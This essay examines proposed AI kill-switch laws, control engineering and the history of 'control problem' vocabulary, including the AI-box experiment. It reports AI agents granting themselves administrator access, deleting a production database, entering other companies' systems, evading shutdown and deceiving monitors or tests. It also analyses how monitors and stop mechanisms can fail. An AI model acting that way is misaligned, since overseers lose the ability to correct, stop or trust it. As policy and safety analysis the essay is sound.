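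Requiring renewable licences for chips would reach some copies that the developer doesn't control, which none of the bills clearly does. It wouldn't affect chips that people already own. A licence would also apply to the whole chip, so refusing to renew it would stop a hospital's software along with a rogue agent if they shared the hardware. Whoever issued the licences would have a great deal of power over everyone who depended on the chips.

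### Objections to a legal kill switch

Anything that can stop an important service is an attractive target. Lieu notes that an iPhone has a kill switch, which lets the owner erase a stolen phone remotely. In 2012 hackers got into journalist Mat Honan's Apple account and used that feature to erase his phone, tablet and laptop. Someone who took over an AI company's switch could cut off every business that relied on its models, or disable the switch just before an attack.

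The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this risk by leaving the controls with the company. The Secretary would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so a hacker inside the government would still have to fool the staff. The drawback, as DW points out, is that the law would work only if profit-driven companies cooperated. The company also has to keep its own agents away from the controls. OpenAI's agents made themselves administrators in July, and an agent with that kind of access might be able to interfere with a badly placed switch.

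Another complaint is that the phrase "kill switch" is misleading. Axios states that there is no red button that can shut off AI. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act is more realistic than its title, since it lists several functions and names the people who would decide. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes it as "the catch" that the Trump administration would choose when to use the power. A government could misuse it to punish a company it disliked, or hold back to protect one it favoured. The bill requires a report to Congress after every order, which would help expose the first kind of abuse but not the second, because there would be no report without an order.

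Paul worried about the breadth of Kennedy's bill and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for checking prescriptions. Under the thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act, hardly any of them would. But a doctor's software may run on a large model that belongs to someone else, and then the doctor needs to know what happens when that model stops. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider smaller steps, such as slowing the model or disabling one ability, and moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version may not help if it has the same fault.

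The most serious objection is that monitoring matters more than the switch. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. A switch would have helped only if someone had been watching at the time. Lieu adds that when Anthropic reviewed its security tests after OpenAI's disclosure, it found three occasions since April on which Claude models had got into other companies' systems. Anthropic apparently hadn't known about these until the review, so it would have had no reason to use a switch.

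The AI Kill Switch Act does little about this. A company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but the bill doesn't require the company to look for incidents. A company that monitored its agents carefully would therefore have more to report than one that didn't. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would shorten the deadline to seven days, but that would help only with incidents somebody has noticed. Newsom's proposal to put inspectors inside the companies would address the problem more directly.

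#### Is a modest switch worth having?

Semafor objects that clever models can copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, and reports that researchers have caught them trying all three. A legal kill switch would probably fail against a superintelligence that could do these things reliably, but that isn't a good reason to reject one for the systems of 2026. OpenAI took nine days after discovering what its agents had done to find and shut down the last version of the models involved. Nothing in its account suggests that this version was hiding. A company that kept a list of everything it was running, and could stop all of it with one command, might have shut the models down the same day.

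The risk is that people will be reassured by the law's name and think they have solved the control problem. Bostrom had a similar worry about physical confinement but still thought it worth using. A legal kill switch is also worth using, as long as nobody treats it as permission to build something it couldn't stop.

### How far the proposals secure the five assumptions

The proposals most strengthen the assumption that someone is able and willing to act. The AI Kill Switch Act names an official, gives that official a legal power, and keeps an order in force while the company appeals. It can't guarantee that the official will have the courage to use the power against a popular product. It also doesn't specify when an order ends or what a company must show before turning the system back on. Restarting would be easy, since the company has to preserve the weights.

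The bill makes a useful start on limiting the disruption of a shutdown by preferring a proportionate response to an all-or-nothing one. But a backup has to be built and paid for before the emergency, and the bill only requires the Secretary to consider backups. The switch would reach few copies of the AI beyond those on the company's own service. The company would still be largely responsible for noticing danger in time.

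If a machine sabotages a shutdown, the bill treats that as grounds for a government order. By then the company has already tried to stop the machine and met resistance, and the order would require it to try again. Regular drills would be more useful, with inspectors picking a date and watching the company stop a model that is in use. The bill doesn't require drills, and officials would check that a shutdown had worked only after ordering a real one.

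Lieu rejects the retort. He thinks too many AI systems have "a gas pedal and no brake", and wants the law to require the brake. LeCun used the same comparison in 2019 to argue that nobody would be stupid enough to leave the brakes out. Moran is a little closer to the retort, because in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu he talks about making sure people "keep" the capability to control what they build, which suggests they already have it.

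Even so, Lieu and Kennedy both talk as though the main obstacle to a kill switch were that nobody had made the companies build one. Lieu sees no reason why AI should be "the one machine we cannot turn off". Kennedy's worst case is a model that improves itself until people can't effectively control it, but that is the case in which a switch is least likely to work. Jason Goldman, one of Newsom's four advisers, is more careful and lists "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

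## Is this the same "control" that control engineers study?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with steering dynamic systems by feedback. Engineers use it to keep aircraft level and ovens at the right temperature, and they were solving "control problems" long before Bostrom used the name for a problem about superintelligence. The two fields share some history and mathematics, but a control engineer usually starts with a target that somebody has already chosen, while people who worry about superintelligence worry largely that the target will be wrong.

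### How feedback works

A car's cruise control is a familiar example. The car is the plant, the engineers' term for the system being controlled. Its speed is its state, meaning what an engineer needs to know about it now to predict what it will do next. The throttle setting is the input, and 100 km/h is the target. A sensor measures the speed, and the controller opens or closes the throttle to reduce the gap between the speed and the target. When the car slows on a hill, the gap grows and the controller opens the throttle, without needing any information about the hill itself. This loop of measuring and correcting is called feedback.

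The simplest mathematical version has one number for the state, *x*, and one for the input, *u*:

*x*(next) = 1.2*x* + *u*

Suppose *x* measures how far the system has drifted from where it should be, so the target is *x* = 0, and *x* starts at 1. With no input, the drift grows by 20% at every step. If the controller measures *x* and sets the input to *u* = −0.7*x*, the next state is 1.2*x* − 0.7*x* = 0.5*x*, so the drift halves at every step.

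| Step | Controller off (*u* = 0) | Target 0 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.031 | 4.875 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.001 | 4.996 |

With the controller off, the state reaches about 6.2 after ten steps. A hovering drone is similar, because it stays level only through constant small corrections. So in engineering too, cutting the power is not always safe. But "off" here means that the controller stops while the plant keeps going. Someone who unplugs a dangerous AI usually wants to stop the plant instead.

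Engineers call a system stable if it settles back after a small push. The example is unstable without feedback, because each step multiplies the drift by 1.2, and stable with feedback, because each step halves it. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. The example is controllable, since an input of 5.8 would take it from 1 to 7 in one step. A system is observable if the engineer can work out its state from the available measurements.

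Good feedback also has to be prompt. Suppose the same controller always acts on a measurement that is two steps old. The state first climbs to 1.44, then swings to about −1.9 and then to about 2.8, and the swings keep growing. Each correction would have been right two steps earlier. The example also shows that a late correction can be worse than a weak one. Wiener's worry about operators who learn too late when to turn a machine off is a version of this problem.

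### What engineers call a control problem

Textbooks define control engineering by the result somebody wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) quotes one that gives the objective as making some output "behave in a desired way" by manipulating an input. To make "desired" precise, engineers write a cost function, a formula that gives a worse score to worse behaviour. The control problem is then to choose the inputs that minimise the total cost.

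In the example, the cost of each step might be *x*² + 1.79*u*², which penalises both drift and effort. Under the rule *u* = −0.7*x*, the total cost is about 2.5. A more forceful rule, *u* = −1.2*x*, removes the drift in one step but raises the total to about 3.6, because effort is weighted so heavily. With these weights, *u* = −0.7*x* is the best possible rule. If effort had a lower weight, a more forceful rule would be best.

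Engineers can calculate the best rule for a given cost function, but somebody has to supply that function. In model predictive control, for example, the controller plans ahead and then replans at every step. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), a professional body for control engineers, lists three ingredients for this method: a model of the system, its operating limits and a "user-defined cost function".

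Suppose the user mistakenly enters a target of 5 instead of 0. The controller then needs a slightly different rule, *u* = −0.7(*x* − 5) − 1, in which the constant −1 stops the system growing once it reaches 5. The next state is 0.5*x* + 2.5, so the distance from 5 halves at every step, as the last column of the table shows. This controller is excellent by every textbook test because it is stable, removes errors quickly and will hold the system at 5 indefinitely. If 5 is a dangerous temperature, better engineering only makes the system reach it more reliably.

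Bostrom's problem begins here. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* raises the same objection to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine chooses actions that it expects to achieve its objectives. He argues that people can seldom specify those objectives completely and correctly in the real world. Control engineering has the same structure, and engineers do get targets wrong. This usually does little harm because the plant is limited, the error soon shows, and the controller does nothing to stop them from entering a new target.

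Some control targets may have no correct value. A blog essay, *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), quotes the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued in 1973 that a society with many competing values has no undisputed public good, so it makes little sense to talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems. A machine that runs an economy would face this difficulty, which an oven controller never does.

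### How engineers stop a machine

Factory engineers have thought about off switches more carefully than most people who say "just unplug it". An international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways to stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a maker of robot arms, summarises:

- Category 0 removes the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to an orderly stop and then removes the power.
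- Category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on.

Pulling the plug is a category 0 stop. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial switches, calls this an "uncontrolled stop" because nothing controls the machine as it comes to rest without power. According to a motor manual from JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. A heavy spinning wheel, for example, may stop sooner if its motor still has power to brake it.

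A second standard, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), covers the emergency stop itself. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those for which a stop would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop must work at all times, respond to a single human action and override every other function, without interfering with protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop must not create new hazards, so some equipment may have to keep running. For example, a magnetic chuck is an electromagnet that grips a piece of metal while a machine works on it. If the magnet lost power while the machine was still turning, the metal could fly off.

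Under the standard, an emergency stop is also a "complementary protective measure" and may not replace other safeguards. An earlier edition, ISO (1996), had already described it as a backup in case something else failed. A factory owner could not leave the guard off a saw and rely on the emergency stop instead. So the engineers who require an off switch on almost every machine reject the argument that having one makes a machine safe.

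Two other rules in the standard are harder to meet with AI. The first is that the designer must make the stop safe enough that the person pressing the button doesn't have to consider the consequences first. An operator halting a model that hospitals rely on would have to consider them unless backups were already in place. The second is that resetting the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to decide separately to start it again. This gives impatient managers time to reconsider, though they may not use it.

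An orderly stop can give an AI agent a chance to resist being shut down, a problem that engineers don't face with a saw or a motor. Suppose an agent is moving records from one database to another. Cutting it off halfway might leave both databases damaged. A category 1 stop can prevent this by letting the transfer finish or reversing it, but it also gives the agent time and working access after it has learned that it is about to stop. This is harmless if the agent is indifferent to stopping and dangerous if it isn't. A sensible compromise is to cut the agent off at once and let simple, separate software clean up the databases.

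### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Engineers were studying feedback long before Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948. In 1868, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed the governors that regulate the speed of engines. Wiener extended the idea beyond engineering by treating control in general as the use of communication and feedback to steer a system towards a goal. Chin and colleagues trace many later ideas of control, including those of military and management writers, to cybernetics and control theory.

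In his 1960 article, Wiener looked back at the book and turned to the goal itself. He warned that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want, and not "a colorful imitation" that could pass for it.

His most worrying example was a machine that learns when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because humanity might be gone before it had enough experience of real wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. The learning would work perfectly, but the designers would have given the machine the wrong goal, as if they had entered a 5 in the worked example.

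Wiener also used old stories about magic that takes people literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after a machine kills his son. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water and doesn't know the spell to stop it. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts that he chops the broom in half with a hatchet and ends up with two brooms carrying water. He uses the hatchet as an off switch, and it fails because he has misunderstood what he is trying to stop.

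Wiener didn't think engineering could settle what people should want. His later book *God & Golem, Inc.* paired power with control, but paired "the evaluation of human purposes with ethics". Control engineers mostly developed the first pair, with great success. People working on the AI control problem have had to deal with the second pair as well, which is one reason they have proved fewer theorems.

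### Is the AI the controller or the plant?

An AI system can occupy either position in a feedback loop, and the off switch does something different in each.

When an AI balances an electricity grid or flies a drone, it is the controller. Turning it off is like setting the control input *u* to 0, and whether that is safe depends on how the grid or drone behaves without that input. Engineers usually keep a simpler controller in reserve. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, mention systems that switch from the AI to a traditional controller when a measurement crosses a safety threshold. They note that this works for many kinds of AI but limits what the AI can do.

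When people try to make a language model behave, the model is the plant and the people, or their software, are the controller. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a common training method in these terms. Developers use people's feedback on a model's answers to build a second model that scores the answers. The scores act as the feedback signal, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to improve its scores. The loop resembles cruise control, with the scoring model in place of the speedometer. Unlike a speedometer, which measures speed, the scoring model only estimates what people would approve of.

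Other methods leave the weights alone and correct the model while it runs, which takes less computation than retraining it. Some use a control barrier function, which measures how much room is left before a system enters a forbidden region. In the worked example, *x* must never exceed 5, and the safety rule lets the remaining room shrink by no more than half at each step. If *x* is 4, there is 1 unit of room left, so the next value can be at most 4.5. With no input *x* would rise to 4.8, and a proposed input of +1 would bring it to 5.8, so the filter replaces that input with −0.3. It leaves safe inputs unchanged. In a language model, the forbidden region might be toxic text, and somebody has to decide what counts as toxic.

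#### When the plant understands the controller

Most control theory assumes, often without saying so, that the system being controlled is unaware of the controller and won't change its behaviour because it is being watched. Draughts and thick walls may make a room's temperature harder to control, but the room won't stay cooler just while someone is reading the thermostat.

Feedback tolerates ordinary errors well. Suppose the sensor in the example reports only half the true drift. The controller sets *u* to −0.35*x*, the next state is 0.85*x*, and the drift still shrinks, only more slowly. The controller keeps the system stable as long as the sensor reports more than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the true drift, which is a wide margin by engineering standards.

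The margin is much less reassuring if the plant can influence the reading and has something to gain by doing so. A plant whose goal is to drift can report 0 at every step. The controller then does nothing, and the state grows by 20% a step, as it would with the controller off, while the operator's charts show no deviation. A plant could also behave well while engineers measure its properties and differently afterwards, so that they design the controller for behaviour the plant no longer shows. Language models that recognise when they are being tested already pose a mild form of this problem.

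Wiener distinguished obstacles from opponents. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* explains the distinction through his image of a demon that adapts like a player in a game, which is more dangerous than one that lashes out at random. The adaptive demon doesn't need a mind. A machine can learn to beat its designer at a game if the legal moves are known, there is a clear way to score them, and the machine can adjust its moves to score higher. The draughts programs of the 1950s had already done so.

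To deal with opponents, engineers can design for the worst disturbance within some limit, or use game theory to plan against a rival who is planning against them. But these methods need an assumption about what the rival can do, which is hard to make for a system more capable than its designers. The same essay makes the reverse complaint about people who write about AI risk. If they assume an adversary that anticipates every move and can escape any prison, they have assumed that nothing can stop it, and spending a lot of money on mathematics looks like a disappointing answer. The complaint is fair against anyone who assumes all of this at the start, but weaker against research on how to avoid building such an adversary.

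### Can control theory help to align AI?

In *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He says that much alignment research consists of tests on particular models, and that the results are hard to generalise. Control engineers, by contrast, can often prove that a system will stay within bounds over a range of conditions, or at least that it will do so with high probability. Perrier also wants researchers to say where in a system each safeguard acts, so that they can check whether a safeguard in one layer interferes with another. He sets out ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to laws and institutions.

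In Perrier's toy model of the approach, the state is the list of an AI model's weights. The input is the adjustment that training makes to those weights at each step, with some random noise. The output is a single score for the AI model's behaviour, calculated as a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise. The controller is meant to keep this score near what he calls a "policy-defined target", such as a limit on toxicity.

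The standard methods work in this setting, but they rely heavily on two assumptions. The first is that behaviour depends on the weights in a simple and known way, which is far from true of a large language model. Perrier describes this relationship as the simplest possible stand-in, which leaves a gap for later research to fill, if it can. The second is the target, which comes from a policy outside the mathematics. Perrier suggests that the precision of control theory could help with badly specified objectives. It could help people notice that an objective is vague or conflicts with another, but not that a precise objective is the wrong one, as with the controller that holds 5.

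Ullrich and colleagues, several of whom are control engineers, are more cautious about borrowing the methods directly. Control theory was developed for systems that engineers could describe in explicit equations. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes down equations for it that people can analyse. Many AI systems also have no state that changes over time. A program that labels photographs, for example, takes in a picture and outputs a word. It has no state that could return to normal after a disturbance, so the engineer's idea of stability doesn't apply. Ullrich and colleagues therefore propose to redefine terms like stability for different classes of AI system before trying to prove anything.

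*When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work in which engineers use language models to help design controllers. It also covers work that treats a language model as a dynamic system to find out whether it is controllable and observable. Here "controllable" has its textbook meaning, that some input can lead the model to a given output. Knowing this is useful but not obviously reassuring, because a model that the right prompt could steer to any output could also be steered to instructions for a bomb.

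### Yampolskiy's argument from control theory

Roman Yampolskiy draws the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. In *On Controllability of AI*, he argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI and cites established results from several fields, including control theory, as evidence.

Yampolskiy first asks what kind of control people want, and imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that exercise would do them good. The first two are close to stop categories 0 and 1. Yampolskiy thinks that moving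 down this list means giving up control in the hope of safety, and that no option guarantees both.

His proof that explicit control is impossible uses the order "Disobey!" A machine that obeys this order has disobeyed, and a machine that disobeys has obeyed. The paradox shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but it has little bearing on whether a machine can reliably follow the order to stop, which contains no contradiction.

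He calls control theory "directly applicable" to superintelligence, arguing that engineers can redesign any controlled system so that a separate regulator governs the part that makes decisions. He then points out that some systems are uncontrollable or unobservable in the textbook sense, which is true but doesn't show that an AI system is one of them. Textbook controllability also isn't quite what safety requires. It means that people can move a system to every possible state, including terrible ones, as a driver can steer a car off a cliff. Safety only requires that people keep the system out of the terrible states, so an uncontrollable system can still be harmless if the part that nobody can influence dies away by itself.

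Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the theorem concerns the best possible regulator, and one that is merely good enough can often work with much less than a model of the system. The rule *u* = −0.7*x* contains no model of why the drift grows by 20% per step, and it would still reduce the drift as long as that growth stayed below 70%. A superintelligence can't be described by a single number, and nobody knows how large the equivalent margin would be.

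The same is true of another result he quotes from Ashby, that a regulator which works by correcting errors can never be perfect, because it has to detect an error before it can act. In the example, the drift never quite reaches 0. After ten steps it is less than a thousandth of its original size, which most engineers would consider good enough. Yampolskiy wouldn't, because he holds that partial safety is not enough when the danger is extinction. That is a serious position about how much risk is acceptable, and the mathematics neither supports nor refutes it.

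Ashby's law of requisite variety is more useful for judging the off switch. Roughly, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of problem that need different treatment. A thermostat that can only turn on the heating can't cool a room in a heatwave. An off switch has one response, so it suits problems that end when the machine stops. It can't replace a bad target with a better one or undo harm already done.

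### Have people actually confused the two?

The clearest link between the two meanings comes from within engineering. In April 2017 Edwin Chong, then president of the IEEE Control Systems Society, wrote a column called "The Control Problem", which is listed on the society's *President's Message* (2026) page and quoted in *On Controllability of AI*. Chong wrote that, in control terms, the AI problem arises from a lack of controllability and from the instability "(of sorts)" of controllers, and that it amounts to "controlling controllers". He thought the problem belonged in his field and was not very different, at least in principle, from those in control textbooks.

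It would be harsh to call this a mistake. Chong hedged, he knew he was translating between fields, and "controlling controllers" describes the situation well. But only part of the situation resembles a textbook control problem, in which the student is given the cost function. With AI, someone has to find out what humanity wants, and the system being controlled may understand the methods used to control it.

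Yampolskiy is the closest example in the other direction. He applies textbook results to a problem they were not designed for, but he too does this openly and gives his reasons. The 2019 blog essay calls people who worry about an AI takeover "aspiring control theorists" as a joke at their expense, so it is not evidence that anyone took them for engineers.

There is therefore little evidence that people confuse the two meanings of "control". Documented cases are hard to find of an engineer who hears "control problem" and thinks of stability, or of a reader who hears that control theory is a mature science and concludes that someone has solved the AI version, though both mistakes are plausible. A few borrowed words and two people reasoning by analogy do not show that the misunderstanding is common.

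Ambiguous vocabulary is easier to document. Ullrich and colleagues note that some machine-learning researchers use "stability" for a model that keeps working when its data change, while control engineers use it for a system that settles down over time. Russell, in an essay for BBVA OpenMind, defines the AI control problem as ensuring that systems of arbitrarily high intelligence "remain strictly under" human control, which sounds more like engineering than Bostrom's definition does. "AI control" is now also the name of a research programme on safeguards that should hold even if the model is untrusted and tries to get round them. One of the older definitions that Yampolskiy collected instead uses the term for making sure that AI systems try to do the right thing.

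Chin and colleagues think the problem is more than a difference in vocabulary, because people who write about losing control of AI rarely say what control is. They reject the engineering definitions as too narrow, since a teacher can be in control of a class without any of the physical means those definitions assume. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and then reliably achieve them. Control theory covers how to achieve goals reliably but leaves the choice of goals to the customer.

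On their definition, control belongs to people and concerns the things people care about, so people can lose it without any machine gaining it. One of their examples is a court system swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. Every model involved might do what its user asked and stop as soon as anyone told it to, and the courts still couldn't do their job.

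## Did talk of control and containment invite these misreadings?

The vocabulary of AI control may have misled people by suggesting imprisonment. Writers on AI risk spent years describing boxes, gatekeepers, tripwires and genies, and anyone who pictures a dangerous AI as a prisoner will naturally ask why the guard doesn't cut the power. Confusing the AI control problem with an engineer's control problem seems to have been rare.

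The charge could mean that talk of control and containment gave people the idea of replying "just unplug it", or only that it helped an existing idea spread. It could also mean that such talk led readers to think Bostrom and others were proposing containment. Evidence against one of these claims needn't count against the others.

### One machine and one gatekeeper

The prison picture comes mainly from the AI-box experiment, which Yudkowsky described on his website in 2002. He begins with an imaginary conversation in which one person asks why the builders of an AI don't "just" keep it in sealed hardware, where it can communicate only with its programmers. The other replies that an AI much cleverer than people would persuade them to let it out. The first person can't imagine what the AI could say, so the other proposes a test in which a human plays the AI.

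The players meet in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count, and the AI player can't offer real money. The AI player can otherwise lie, including about the results of any tests the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary machine. The gatekeeper must keep talking but can refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. The AI player pays a gatekeeper who holds out, and the payment was $10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, in July.

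Yudkowsky played the AI in both games, and both gatekeepers let him out. RationalWiki's article *AI-box experiment* quotes him on three later games, which had stakes of up to $5,000. He won one and lost two. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he called the experiment the least impossible of the "impossible" things he had accomplished.

He has never explained how he won. Under his rules, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. He reasoned that if people knew what had persuaded a gatekeeper, they would say it wouldn't have worked on them. He rightly called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Other people have since played the game and published some transcripts. Gatekeepers who win seem more willing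 to publish, so the transcripts are a poor guide to how often the AI gets out.

Under the rules of Yudkowsky's game, most of what the "just unplug it" reply assumes is true. The gatekeeper knows that the machine may be dangerous, has sole authority to release it and guards the only copy. The only loss from keeping it confined is whatever good it might have done. Yudkowsky excluded committees from the standard game, as well as a night janitor with a phone, whom a real AI might persuade instead. Of the reply's five assumptions, the game leaves only one seriously in doubt, that the machine does not prevent people from stopping it. This was a sensible way to test a claim about persuasion, but someone who remembers only the scene will remember a single machine that one person can keep locked up.

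In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) looked for ways to control an oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions, and called the search "a generally discouraging exercise". They recommended physical isolation in every case but considered it insufficient, and they found faults in the other methods too. Even so, they thought an oracle would be easier to control than a machine free to act, and saw this as a reason to direct research towards oracles. So people who wrote about boxes recommended them as a precaution as well as trying to show that they fail.

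Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom mainly asked whether people could keep an oracle contained and get safe answers from it, not what to do about a rival's unrestrained machine. A reader who first learned about the subject from a paper on containment could easily conclude that a good enough box would solve the whole problem.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's chapter on the control problem covers capability control before motivation selection and gives it about twelve pages, roughly twice as many. Besides boxes and tripwires, he describes incentive methods, which put the system in an environment where it has strong reasons of its own not to do harm, and stunting, which limits its internal abilities. The next chapter introduces systems that carry out one command and then wait for another. Bostrom calls them genies, a word most people know from stories in which somebody owns the lamp.

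Parts of the book don't fit the prison picture. One incentive method relies on several AI systems of similar ability keeping each other in check, so there is no single prisoner. The owl on the cover comes from a fable in which sparrows plan to raise an owl as their servant, and only one of them wants to work out how to tame it before they bring it home. Taming is closer to motivation selection than to caging. Two later chapters deal with giving a machine good values. But someone who stopped after the chapter on the control problem would have read much more about limiting a machine than about shaping its goals.

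### What readers took from Bostrom

Two reviews of Bostrom's book show no clear sign that its vocabulary misled the reviewers about what he was proposing. The science editor of the Financial Times found some of the language opaque but understood the main point, that society should start thinking about how to give future machines positive values. The Guardian's reviewer was more sceptical, but on the grounds that existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense, an objection unrelated to containment.

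Brian Clegg's review, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, is more ambiguous. Clegg wanted more about pulling the plug, so he evidently didn't think Bostrom was relying on it. Reading about boxes and tripwires may have made him think of the power station, but he may equally have had the idea before reading the book.

Summaries are more likely to cause this misreading because they keep the headings and drop the qualifications. A 2014 commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies introduces both classes of solution, then discusses only the four kinds of capability control. Shortform's *Regulation of AI*, a popular summary of Bostrom's ideas, comes closer to presenting containment as the plan. Under the heading "Applying Physical Containment", it says people would need a way to assess an AI's abilities and motives before it became able to get past the barriers.

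Yet the paragraph above that heading warns that a sufficiently intelligent AI could eventually escape physical containment. Shortform's *How to Control AI* also explains that good motives may matter most because other controls are only temporary. A person who skimmed the headings might think Bostrom wanted to lock the machine up, but reading the text would correct that impression.

### The retort came first

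Turing mentioned turning off the power half a century before the AI-box experiment, and Wiener was already answering something close to the off-switch reply in 1960, so the idea can't have come from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Some influence from the word "control" is harder to rule out, because Wiener had put it in the subtitle of *Cybernetics* in 1948. But people could have thought of the reply without that word, since they know that computers run on electricity.

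To some extent, talk of containment was a response to people who already thought AI would be easy to contain. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the person who wants the sealed hardware holds this view. Yudkowsky's policy was to play the AI-box experiment only against people who advocated an AI box and couldn't imagine an AI persuading them to open it.

Critics of containment were winning the debate, but their rebuttals may have helped to spread the idea of the box and narrowed the discussion. A newcomer who suggests a box is usually told that nobody can contain something smarter than themselves. If the newcomer doubts this, the conversation turns to whether intelligence is a kind of magic, or whether the secret games prove anything. Other objections get less attention, such as that an owner may want to let a useful machine out, or that a competitor may never put theirs in a box.

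People also kept making the retort after researchers adopted the word "alignment". A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the change in vocabulary to a November 2014 essay in which Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem". Yudkowsky adopted "alignment" in 2015. In 2018 a newsletter and a research forum used the word in their names, and by then the researcher Paul Christiano had renamed his blog from AI Control to AI Alignment. In 2023 British officials were still asking whether people could just unplug a dangerous AI, and in September 2026 Trump said there would always be something to stop one.

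If the word "control" had been the main cause of the retort, the retort should have become less common as the word went out of use. Nobody seems to have kept count, so a few later examples don't show whether it did. The word also never fully went out of use. Russell returned to it for the subtitle of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the same year he called the off-switch reply perhaps the most common one. Specialists also changed their vocabulary more than the public did, so many people who give the retort may never have heard either term.

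### Why specialists changed their terms

Some people who worry about AI have criticised the term "control problem". Yudkowsky objects in *AI alignment* that the term can sound adversarial, as though a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and people had to wrestle with it. He prefers "alignment" because it suggests pointing the rocket in the right direction as part of building it.

He doesn't mention off switches there, but his comparison helps explain why the wording might matter. Cutting the power is an obvious move when the task is to overpower a machine, but not when it is to aim a rocket, because turning off the engine doesn't help anyone reach the destination.

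Christiano changed his terminology to "alignment" after some people expressed concern about the term "the control problem". He also noticed a small difference in meaning, since putting an AI in a very secure box is one way of coping with the control problem but doesn't align the AI. The new term therefore excludes boxing by definition.

This is some evidence that insiders thought "control" gave the wrong impression, but not that they blamed it for the off-switch reply. Yudkowsky's colleagues had another reason to want a new term. They thought their old one, "Friendly AI", didn't sound neutral enough.

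"Alignment" isn't clear to everyone either. *The problem with the word alignment* lists six problems that different people call by that name, from preventing AI agents from taking over to making sure that AI doesn't erode human agency. In the LessWrong discussion, someone who teaches undergraduates at Smith College prefers "AI safety", saying it is far clearer to people unfamiliar with the issues. This is one teacher's impression, but teachers see how newcomers react, while most of the other people in this argument are specialists guessing how their words sound to outsiders.

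### "Kill switch" and what it leaves out

By 2026, the image most of the public encountered was the kill switch. Wintermeier argues in *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think* (2026) that this metaphor accounts for neither the technology nor the people involved. He cites Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who says that advanced models depend on many distributed technologies that a single switch can't control. Wintermeier adds that the metaphor obscures human decisions about who oversees a model and who is responsible when it gets out of control.

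His objection applies to the retort as well as to the proposed laws. Someone who pictures a switch assumes that it would work on every copy of the system and that somebody is ready to press it. STOA (2021), the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, made the related point that calling AI "trustworthy" can make a system sound like a person, and so divert accountability from the people responsible for using it.

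Wintermeier mainly criticises people who want a new safeguard, whereas people who say "just unplug it" think they already have one. The metaphor may help the second group dismiss the first, because a campaign to give AI an off switch invites the answer that every computer already has one. Wintermeier reports that Trump has opposed a kill switch as unnecessary regulation, which makes sense if there will always be "a little gear" to stop a robot.

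Some campaigners who use the terms "kill switch" or "off-switch" explain immediately that they don't mean a literal switch. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes it as a set of procedures for quickly shutting down the development and use of advanced AI. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "branding is hard", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that by an "off-switch" he meant the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict AI development, including the means to verify and enforce international agreements, and that this capability did not yet exist.

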